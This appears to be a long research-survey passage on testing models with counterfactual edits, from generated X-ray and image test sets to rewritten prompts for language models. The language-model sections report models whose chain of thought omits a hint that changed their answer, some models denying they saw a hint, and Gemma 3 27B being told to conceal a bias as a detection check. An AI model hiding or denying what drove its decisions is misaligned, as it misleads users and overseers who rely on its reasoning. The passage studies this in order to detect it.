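Some edits, such as making a patient look older or reversing the direction of the X-ray beam, change the whole image, so there is no region to mask. With RadCF, a generator that Xing and colleagues released in September 2026, the tester fills in fields for beam direction, sex, age and effusion instead of supplying a mask or a written description. A learned component converts the fields into the numbers that steer the generator. RadCF inverts an X-ray by following a continuous path from the image to noise, then follows the path back with one field changed.

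The researchers also fitted such fields to RadEdit's generator in place of its text input. They compared the result with RadEdit's masks and with SDXL, a text-only editor, by editing the effusion in 1,000 X-rays and using separate classifiers to check what had changed. The last column shows reversibility as a perceptual difference from the original, where lower is better.

| Editor | Effusion changed as requested | Sex preserved | Beam direction preserved | Difference after the return edit |
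|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, text only | 77.6% | 68.0% | 74.8% | 0.488 |
| RadEdit with a mask | 56.6% | 97.2% | 99.5% | 0.107 |
| RadEdit with fields, no mask | 68.2% | 97.6% | 100% | 0.174 |

The text-only editor made the requested change most often but also made the most unintended changes. The mask preserved the original best but, according to the classifier, left the effusion unchanged in more than 40% of X-rays. Fields fell between the two on both measures. RadCF's edits to small objects can also fail. On another collection, its edits to pacemakers, tubes and other devices succeeded 72.9% of the time.

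Training a generator to edit fields such as beam direction requires labeled X-rays, which many hospitals lack. Xing and colleagues therefore train RadCF on one large collection and adapt it to another. With 5% of the second collection's X-rays, the adapted model changed the beam direction successfully 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same sample.

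In their experiment with planted shortcuts, the edits revealed a growing reliance on beam direction that ordinary testing did not reveal as clearly. The AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers. The researchers then expanded the training data with copies in which the beam direction was reversed. Under the strongest bias, the share of predictions that changed with the direction fell from 59.3% to 11.5%, a larger improvement than they got by duplicating the rarer combinations or by cropping and recoloring images. They also measured this improvement with generated edits, so the classifier may partly have learned to ignore this generator's way of reversing the beam.

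## Test sets generated from text descriptions

A text-to-image model can also make test images without starting from an existing one. A tester might request 100 photographs of dogs and another 100 of dogs on a beach, run the target model on both sets, and compare:

Effect of a condition = accuracy on images generated with it − accuracy on images generated without it

The two sets show different dogs, so the images don't form matched pairs as they do in paired editing, and the tester can't calculate a flip rate. But the generator has no original image to preserve, and the tester can request scenes that nobody has photographed. If artifacts affect both sets equally, they cancel when one set's score is subtracted from the other's.

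Chance affects the comparison more when the images aren't paired. If accuracy is 90% on one set of 100 images and 75% on another set of 100, the 15-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points. Generating more images shrinks that margin but doesn't remove systematic differences between the sets. For example, if most of the generated beach images show dogs running, the pose may explain the drop instead of the beach.

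### Why the word "plate" is not enough

The images that a generator produces for a class name may also differ from those in the dataset. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of plates, which usually have food on them in ImageNet but were almost always empty in Stable Diffusion's images. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labeled only 2% of the images generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". Its accuracy on generated plates was low in every setting, with or without grass, so the 2% doesn't show that it has particular trouble with plates outdoors.

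The generator learned the word "plate" from web captions, where people presumably describe a photograph of dinner by naming the food. A Bing search for plates also returned mostly empty ones. The researchers found similar mismatches for newts and arch bridges. For some classes, such as an unusual dog breed, there may be no wording that makes the generator produce the right image.

### Learning a new word for each class

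Vendrow and colleagues therefore gave the generator a new word for each class, using an existing method called Textual Inversion. A text-to-image model converts every word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Textual Inversion adds an invented word S_c for class c and searches for the embedding v that best helps the model remove noise from real photographs of that class:

v_c = arg min_v E‖ε − ε̂(x_t, "a photo of a S_c"; v)‖²

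As before, x_t is the noisy photograph and ε̂ is the model's estimate of its noise ε. E is an average over photographs and noise. Only v changes, while the model itself stays fixed. The researchers ran 3,000 steps of this search for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A test then has four steps:

1. The tester puts the new word into prompts, such as "a photo of a S_plate" for the base images and "a photo of a S_plate in the grass" for the condition.
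2. Stable Diffusion generates images from both prompts.
3. A filter uses CLIP to compare each image with the captions "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass", and discards images that match either one poorly.
4. The tester averages the classifier's accuracy over all classes with at least five remaining images, and subtracts it from the accuracy on base images of the same classes.

With the learned word, ResNet-50's accuracy was 90% on base images of plates and 75% on plates in the grass. When the researchers requested empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. The classifier was relying on the food, much as ResNet-18 relied on coffee to recognize a mug. The researchers also photographed a real plate on a table and in the grass, with and without food, and the classifier's predictions again suggested that the missing food caused the errors. They used a few photographs of one kind of object,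 so the test supports the explanation but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

The learned word captures whatever the training photographs have in common, including the food. This is useful for testing the effect of grass, because the food stays on the plate. But the base images then also contain the shortcut, so a tester won't discover the model's reliance on food unless they think to remove it.

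Vendrow and colleagues then tested many ImageNet classifiers under 23 conditions. For each one, they plotted the classifiers' accuracy under that condition against their accuracy on base images and fitted a line. A steeper line means that more of the improvement on base images carries over to the condition. "In the water" and "studio lighting" lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but the line for water was steeper. Slopes were generally lowest for lighting, higher for changes to the object, such as its color, and highest for backgrounds. Picking a classifier with better accuracy on base images therefore seems to help less with unusual lighting than with unusual backgrounds.

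### Letting the mistakes suggest the condition

A drop in accuracy does not identify a shortcut, since rain may simply make an object harder to see. The wrong labels tell us more. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, started from a classifier's mistakes and worked back to the conditions that caused them. Their program used two models, Imagen to generate images and Flamingo to write captions:

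1. Imagen generates images from a plain description, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the program collects those that the classifier gets badly wrong.
2. Flamingo captions these images, noting for instance that the fly is on a yellow flower.
3. Imagen generates new images from the caption, and the program checks whether the classifier fails more often than it did with the plain description.
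4. The program tries the caption's sentences separately and drops adjectives, looking for a shorter description that still causes the failure.

The third step tests each caption on new images, which should rule out details that appeared in the first failures by coincidence. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 gave one particular wrong label.

| Object | Condition found | Wrong label | Plain description | With the condition |
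|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | On a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | In a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | Green background | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

Adding the flower to the description made the bee error about 500 times as common, but the error still occurred in fewer than 1 in 100 images. The ratios are large because plain descriptions almost never caused these errors. The program needed 9.1 million plain images of Persian cats to find 20 that the classifier labeled snow leopards. The flower looks like a real shortcut, but the net is less clear, because the classifier may have recognized something fence-like in the picture and chosen the wrong object as the subject.

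These rates don't predict how often the classifier will fail on photographs. It failed on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set but on only 0.48% of the flies generated from a plain description, so the generated flies were much easier to recognize.

Wiles and colleagues checked the first two findings on photographs from Google Image Search, with 30 images per query. Adding "on flower" raised the number of flies labeled as bees from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish labeled as fences from zero to four. Both samples are too small to rule out chance. A larger check tested five ResNet-50s for 36 other mistakes the program had found, with 100 images per query. Six of these occurred in the photographs, and all six were more common when the condition was added to the query. For example, the classifiers labeled 1.1% of robins as hummingbirds, but 10.3% of flying robins.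 The other 30 never occurred, with or without the added condition. The researchers think there were too few photographs to reveal them. This is plausible for such rare errors, but most of the list remains unconfirmed.

The program can also miss a condition that causes more errors but that the generator rarely produces without a specific prompt. When the researchers prompted it for Persian cats walking in snow, the classifier labeled them snow leopards five times as often as it did the cats with a green background.

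### Searching combinations of conditions

Some failures occur only when several conditions are combined. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) searched for them with prompts that varied a minivan's size and color, the viewpoint, the weather and the background. The 18,720 possible combinations were too many to test, so the paper used combinatorial testing, a software engineering technique that covers every combination of any few properties but not every combination of all of them.

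Suppose a minivan can be white or orange, the weather clear or snowy, and the view from the front or the rear. Four descriptions cover every pair of values: white-clear-front, white-snowy-rear, orange-clear-rear and orange-snowy-front. They leave out some sets of three, such as an orange minivan seen from the rear in snow. Metzen and colleagues used 1,230 descriptions to cover every set of three values. They generated 16 images for each description and ranked the descriptions by the classifier's median score, so that a few badly drawn images would have little effect on the ranking.

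The search found that classifiers often mistook a small orange minivan for a snowplow when it was seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest. One classifier, ViT-B/16, made this error on 300 of 1,000 such images, although changing any single property had not misled it. The researchers suggest that snow and orange paint are more common in pictures of snowplows than in pictures of minivans, and that a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plow.

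A second search covered descriptions of people. Some classifiers labeled up to 25% of the images of certain groups, including elderly African men with long hair, as "ape."

To test whether the search could find a known failure, the researchers built 20 car classifiers that each failed on a chosen combination of color, background and car type. With 16 or more images per description, the search ranked the planted failure at or near the top of 100 combinations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than the later versions 2.0 and 2.1, apparently because it followed the descriptions more closely.

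Tests on real photographs supported the finding that the classifiers make this mistake, but not the ranking of classifiers. The researchers picked 16 web images that matched the description behind the snowplow error, and the classifiers mislabeled between six and eight of them as snowplows. VGG16 made the mistake on 25% of the generated images and ConvNeXt-B on only 1%, but on the real photographs they made it on eight and six of the 16. The researchers also had no matching set of ordinary minivans to show how often the classifiers would have made the mistake anyway.

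### Keeping only the hard images

To build a difficult benchmark, *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in generated images. These combinations alone were too easy, because a version of CLIP that scored 74.6% on ImageNet photographs correctly labeled about 94% to 96% of the generated images. The researchers therefore kept only images that four chosen models all mislabeled, and had people check them, which left 4,835.

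Other models also did badly on these images. ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6%, and ViT-L/16's fell from 68.7% to 9.3%. These results are evidence that different models share failures. But the drops of 55 points or more do not measure the effect of backgrounds, textures or materials, because the researchers selected images that had been misclassified. A fair comparison would apply the same selection to images generated without a specified background, texture or material.

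They also tested two vision-language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, by asking each to choose between the correct category and the wrong one that CLIP had scored highest. LLaVA's accuracy was 29.7 points lower than on ImageNet, and MiniGPT-4's fell 16.8 points to 72.0%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so these scores can't be compared with those of ordinary classifiers. Both models are also obsolete, and their results don't show how current ones would perform. Chen and colleagues and Howard and colleagues have since examined newer vision-language models, but they used edited pictures of people to study social bias rather than object recognition.

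### When the generator draws the wrong thing

In a generated test set, each image's label comes from the prompt. If the prompt describes a saltshaker with a slice of lemon but the image shows only the lemon, a classifier that doesn't predict "saltshaker" is correct, but the test counts its answer as an error. The studies checked for such mislabeled images in different ways.

| Study | Check | Result |
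|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Inspection of 2,000 images from plain descriptions | 3.95% showed the wrong class, including 1.45% from the wrong family of objects |
| Metzen and colleagues | CLIP's reading of each car's color, type and background | About 89% matched the description |
| Vendrow and colleagues | CLIP filter for class and condition | Removed 7.4% of base images, 19.7% of those in grass and 70.1% of those with a person |
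| Zhang and colleagues | 679 crowd workers | 91.1% agreement |

Even when a generator's average error rate is low, its mislabeled images can make up a large share of a classifier's apparent failures. Suppose the generator draws the wrong thing in 400 of 10,000 images, and a classifier rejects the requested label for 90% of those 400 and for 2% of the 9,600 correct images. The classifier then makes 360 justified rejections and 192 real mistakes, so the generator caused 65% of the apparent failures. Keeping only images whose requested label several models reject can raise that share further, which is why ImageNet-D needed human checks.

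Subtracting the accuracy on base images removes this problem only if the generator makes errors at the same rate in both sets. It probably makes more errors under unusual conditions, since it was trained on fewer examples of them, and the extra errors then look like an effect of the condition.

Each check has a weakness. CLIP may reject a correct image because the condition makes the object hard to recognize. The target model would probably struggle with that image too, so filtering can understate the model's failures. Vendrow and colleagues, however, confirmed with crowd workers that filtering raised the share of images showing the right object and condition. Zhang and colleagues let workers accept an object that could merely serve the same purpose as the named one, which is a loose standard for a label.

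Metzen and colleagues also checked the images with a second classifier, ConvNeXt-B. It rarely labeled the orange minivans as snowplows, which suggests that the generator had drawn minivans. If every classifier had failed, the test could not have shown whether the classifiers shared a shortcut or the generator had drawn the wrong object. Metzen and colleagues concede that there is no reliable way to identify false alarms caused by drawing errors without a person looking at the images.

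### Datasets from current generators

Newer generators follow descriptions more closely but still make these errors. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, generated 60,000 images with three models released in late 2025: FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. The images cover the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. The researchers inspected the images and found that HunyuanImage had sometimes drawn bulls instead of bullfrogs, so they added scientific names to those prompts and regenerated the images. They describe such errors as few but give no rate, and warn that some may remain.

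Seventeen classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's photographs classified the new images without retraining. The best, Swin-Base, scored 96.9%, against 98.8% on real test photographs. ResNet-50 fell from 93.7% to 84.7%, and the losses across all 17 ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points. Part of each loss may come from errors in how the images were drawn or from general differences between generated and real images.

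The dataset is mainly meant to help develop detectors of generated images. Khan and colleagues do not report accuracy by condition, so their results do not reveal any shortcuts, but the dataset's design would allow a test for them. A program assembled each prompt by choosing the subtype, action, scene, viewpoint and lighting independently, and the researchers saved the prompt with every image. A tester could compare a model's accuracy on deer on a sandy beach with its accuracy on deer in a forest clearing, and the other properties would balance out on average, at least in the prompts. All three generators used the same prompts. A failure on images from only one generator would probably be due to a drawing error or an artifact, while a failure on images from all three would be worth checking on real photographs.

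## Rewriting one fact in a language model's input

To test a language model, a tester can write two versions of a prompt that differ in one fact and check every altered word. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the tester can compare the reasoning as well as the decisions. If the decision changes but the altered fact never appears in the reasoning, anyone who relies on the reasoning to detect shortcuts will miss the shortcut.

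### Hints that change the answer

Early experiments used multiple-choice questions. The tester asks a question once unchanged and once with a hint toward a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that such hints could influence answers without appearing in the explanations.

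Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their responses often left out the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites acknowledgment rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing a hint while giving the hinted answer. But in work by Chua and Evans (2025), as summarized by Arcuschin and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned the influence of such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models.

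Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. These models write out their reasoning and then give the user a separate answer. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". Among 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong option, 55.4% had such a word only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both texts and 11.8% in neither. The reasoning-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

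These figures are rough. The search words include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, and are more likely to appear in a long reasoning text than in a short answer. Young also counted every response that gave the hinted wrong option, without checking what the model answered when there was no hint. On a four-option question, a model that picks a wrong answer at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time.

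In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) counted only answers that switched to the hinted option. In three small models, at least 80% of these answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. But they dispute the usual conclusion that such reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer, because a chain of thought compresses a complicated computation and may be incomplete without being false. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many of the tests, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

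They also generated 128 responses per question. If n of them switched to the hinted option and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k such responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, this chance was close to 0.9 for 16 responses when the hint came from a professor. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option.

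The 0.9 doesn't mean that a single response is likely to mention the hint. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, yet a user who reads one response would usually see no mention. Whether or not the reasoning is merely incomplete, the lack of a mention doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Hiring decisions in realistic prompts

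Names in job applications can suggest a candidate's race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview a candidate and varied the race and gender that the application suggested. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With short, simple prompts, interview rates hardly differed between groups, as earlier studies had found.

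The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

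The effect depended on the rest of the prompt in ways that were hard to predict. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed the description's praise of diversity, which might otherwise have explained the direction of the bias.

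This may be partly because a yes/no decision can change only for candidates near the model's cutoff. Added context could move the cutoff to where more candidates lie, exposing an existing preference. In any case, a null result from a simple prompt is weak evidence that a detailed prompt would also give one.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the model's stated reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed and found no reference to race or gender.

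Removing names may not solve the problem. The researchers added alumni network membership to anonymized résumés, using either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). Models favored the candidates from the historically Black colleges. This could reflect the colleges' reputations as well as race, so the researchers tested the explanation by editing the models' internal activity.

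A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers. From a separate set of prompts, the researchers found the direction u that separates the average list for Black people from the average for white people. They then moved each list v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

If the two group averages lie at 2 and 6 along u, the midpoint is 4, and a list at 5 moves to 4 while everything perpendicular to u stays the same. The edit cut the bias to below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges. Since the direction came from prompts about other matters, this drop is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. The direction may also capture traits that the models associate with race, so the evidence is not conclusive.

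### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice as well as the editing, in a process with six steps:

1. A program sorts a task's inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and proposes attributes that might sway a decision, with instructions for adding and removing each one.
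3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows the instructions to write both versions of each test input.
4. A third model, GPT-5.2, rates up to 100 pairs per attribute on how well they isolate it, from 1 to 5. The attribute survives if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
5. The target model makes a decision on both versions and explains it.
6. GPT-5-mini checks whether the explanations cite the attribute as a reason.

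Comparing two rewritten versions with each other cancels out unintended edits that appear in both. In one example, the original résumé belongs to Geoffrey Sullivan, and the rewritten versions belong to Keisha Sullivan and Emily Sullivan. Both rewrites changed the candidate's gender, so the two differ only in the race that the name suggests.

The judge removed 235 of 556 proposed attributes (42%), including almost two-thirds of those for hiring. Résumé length failed because the longer versions also contained more achievements. School prestige failed because some pairs compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. A person also rated 75 pairs, and 80% of those ratings were within one point of the judge's. The process does not check for attributes that o3 never proposes.

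### Counting the changed decisions

Suppose the target model approves b applications only in the version with the attribute, and c applications only in the version without it. Statisticians call these discordant pairs. The difference in approval rates over N pairs is (b − c)/N. If the attribute has no effect, random variation should produce the two kinds of discordant pair equally often. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

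χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A large χ² gives a small p-value, which is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed if the attribute has no effect. The test excludes pairs with the same decision on both versions.

Testing many attributes produces false alarms. With the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, testing 100 attributes that have no effect would yield about five. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of attributes tested. For 100 attributes, the cutoff becomes 0.0005, and the chance of any false alarm across all the tests is at most 5%.

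They test each attribute on a small batch of inputs first, add more in stages, and stop when the evidence is overwhelming or further testing looks futile. This cuts the cost by about a third. Repeated checks create more chances for false alarms, so the early checks require stronger evidence. After a quarter of the inputs, for instance, the imbalance must be twice as many standard errors from zero as at the end.

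An attribute that passes counts as "unverbalized" if the target model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of its responses to the discordant pairs. Repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it. The 30% threshold is lenient, but only about 8% of attributes had rates between 20% and 40%, so a slightly different threshold would change few results. GPT-5-mini agreed with human readers about whether a response cited the attribute in 84 of 100 cases. In most of its errors, it reported a citation that the readers did not see, so it is more likely to discard a hidden influence than to report a false one.

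As a check, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor applicants with certain attributes and to conceal this in its reasoning. The process found 34 of 40 such biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the process correctly excluded all 40. But they had told the model to always approve or reject based on the attribute, which should be much easier to detect than an influence of a few percentage points.

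### Claude Sonnet 4 and religion

In the loan example from the start, the two applications differ in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. This pair is weak evidence by itself, because the models ran with some randomness and answered each version only once.

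The evidence comes from the whole set. Arcuschin and colleagues report that Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 applications, with p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷. They do not give b and c for this case, but those figures imply about 350 discordant pairs, split roughly 221 to 129:

(221 − 129)² / (221 + 129) = 24.2

The decision therefore changed on about 14% of applications, but most changes canceled each other out, leaving a net gain of 92 approvals. The results table marks this test as stopped early, so it may have used fewer than 2,500 pairs. The p-value is far below any cutoff the researchers used. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, well under the 30% limit.

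The process did not list religion as unverbalized for the other six models because their outputs cited it too often. Some of those models may have been influenced by religion as strongly as Claude, so the result does not show that Claude was influenced most.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The published 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points. All 52 effects that the researchers detected across all tasks passed the stricter McNemar test, but only 35 (67%) have intervals that exclude zero. The intervals are probably too wide because they use the Agresti-Caffo method, which is designed for two independent groups and ignores the pairing. For religion, an interval calculated from the paired test's p-value would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points.

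Arcuschin and colleagues use strict cutoffs that suppress borderline findings, so the number of attributes they found is a lower bound. They also say that their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds for this reason, but strict cutoffs tend to inflate the reported sizes, because an attribute is more likely to clear the cutoff when chance has exaggerated its effect.

### What the search found

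The researchers ran the process on seven models, all from 2025, and three tasks: 1,336 résumés paired with a job description, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows how many models had an unverbalized effect and the range of its size in percentage points.

| Attribute favored | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
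| Racial or ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Fluent Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Proficient English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

An attribute marked with a dash may still have affected decisions. When the researchers also tested proficient English in hiring, it raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the model openly cited it in 79% of responses. Similarly, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized effects in admissions largely because it discussed applicants' backgrounds so often. It discussed one attribute related to race in 67.5% of responses to unedited applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

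The hiring effects are smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found with the same collection of résumés, but in the same direction. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest, based on the consistency across tasks, that safety training meant to prevent discrimination may overcorrect. They have no direct evidence for this. The job description also covered only software engineering, so the preference for women might not hold in other occupations.

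A standard audit of race and gender would have missed the findings on Spanish, English and formality. Alibaba's QwQ-32B favored candidates whose résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job did not require it. A follow-up compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin to test whether language skill or ethnicity explained the preference. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had effects close to zero in most cases. That pattern suggests an ethnic component, but the follow-up used only 200 pairs per language, none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models tested.

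The effect of formal writing is also hard to interpret. In the published example, the casual applicant wants $73,937 to "take a nice vacation, just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants the same amount for a "much-needed" vacation with family. The rewriting changed the purpose of the loan as well as the tone, and Gemma 3 27B's response rejecting the casual version included criticism of that purpose. A neutral paraphrase would have helped show how much of the effect comes from rewording alone.

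Training a model to reason did not make these influences more visible. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share the same base model, but only QwQ-32B had reasoning training. On loans, QwQ-32B cited 97.0% of its significant effects and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct cited 97.2%, leaving three uncited for each model. The advantage that Chua and Evans found for reasoning models may therefore apply more to planted hints, which are easy to point out, than to associations from training.

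### When the difference should matter

These probes measure whether a fact changes a decision, but people must still judge whether it should. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes that judgment in its dataset of about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. An automated process, following a policy written with domain experts, labeled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires. For example, a user's sex should not affect advice on formatting a spreadsheet.

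Their prompts ask for open-ended answers, so there is no yes/no decision to compare. Two answers can use different words and give the same advice, or both read well while making different assumptions about the user. Demir and colleagues therefore define counterfactual invariance by what an answer conveys. For prompts x and x′ that differ in an irrelevant attribute, they require

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h

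where Y is the answer and H(Y) stands for its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone.

They report that standard reinforcement learning improves answers overall but widens the gap in quality between demographic groups. In this training, a reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Their reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. The training method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't train the model to treat prompts about different groups alike.

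No general formula computes H, so their remedy works with scores instead. Suppose answers to a prompt about a woman average 5 and answers to the matching prompt about a man average 6. A program changes "he" to "she" in the man's answers, and the reward model scores them again under the woman's prompt. If they now average 5, the two sets of answers are equally good and the original gap came from the reward model. If they still average 6, the man received better answers. With r for the score and τ for the swap of words, training minimizes

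½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where y and y′ are answers to x and x′, and E is an average over answers. The penalty applies only to pairs whose label says that the difference is irrelevant.

Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduce the differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and that the models still adapt when the attribute is relevant. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal treatment. If a model advised women to accept a salary offer and men to negotiate, and the reward model scored both kinds of advice equally, the penalty would be zero.

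## Separating an attribute's effect from the effect of rewording

A language model may change its answer when a tester rewrites a sentence without altering any facts. If a diagnosis changes when "he" becomes "she", the cause could therefore be the wording or the patient's sex. Yang and colleagues call such edits compound treatments, a term from the statistics of cause and effect, where a treatment has a single well-defined effect only if every way of giving it produces the same result. A text can convey a patient's sex through a pronoun, a first name or the word "female", and a model may respond differently to each.

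One experiment tested how much wording matters by itself, using 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's sex had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender terms changed 14.9% of the answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, while paraphrasing one sentence in each question changed 14.1%. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.27), but a tester who saw only the 14.9% might have reported a serious gender bias.

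A larger version changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases (p = 0.038). It therefore seemed to respond to gender, but about four-fifths of the 7.4% would have appeared without any change of gender.

### Matching the size of the edit

Heavier rewriting changes more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees and asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether each patient could manage at home. Changing 5% of the tokens (words and word fragments) flipped 6% of the answers, while changing 60% flipped 14%.

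A fair paraphrase must therefore change about as much text as the edit under test. Their program measures the share of tokens the edit changed and prompts GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share. It repeats the request until the two shares are within half a percentage point, up to 50 times. If no attempt comes that close, it normally uses the closest one that changes less text than the edit. A simpler baseline puts one irrelevant sentence in front of every description, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

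Because the flip rate misses changes in probability that stay on one side of the cutoff, they also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_k P(k)·log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ_k Q(k)·log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two versions have no possible answer in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, it is 0.021. For each description i, the program then calculates

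Δ_i = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

A paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is above zero by more than chance would explain. The subtraction accounts for descriptions that make a model unstable under any change.

### Retesting medical findings

Yang and colleagues applied this method to a result from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a language model edited 100 patient descriptions in four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound unsure, or added colorful language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could stay at home, should visit a clinic or needed resources such as tests. The models' decisions varied more between versions than the students' did, and Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that models are more sensitive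 to gender and style.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 3.1 models and compared each edit with a matched paraphrase. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, two models and five measures. Five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved colorful language and the smaller model, and they came from two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Gender had no significant effect in any test.

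With only 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed small effects. The original study used other models, including GPT-4, so the new results don't directly overturn it. The medical students saw no paraphrases, so the models may still be more sensitive than people to rewording in general.

To check that the method can detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after paraphrasing. This shows that the method can detect a large effect, but it gives little evidence about whether it can detect small biases.

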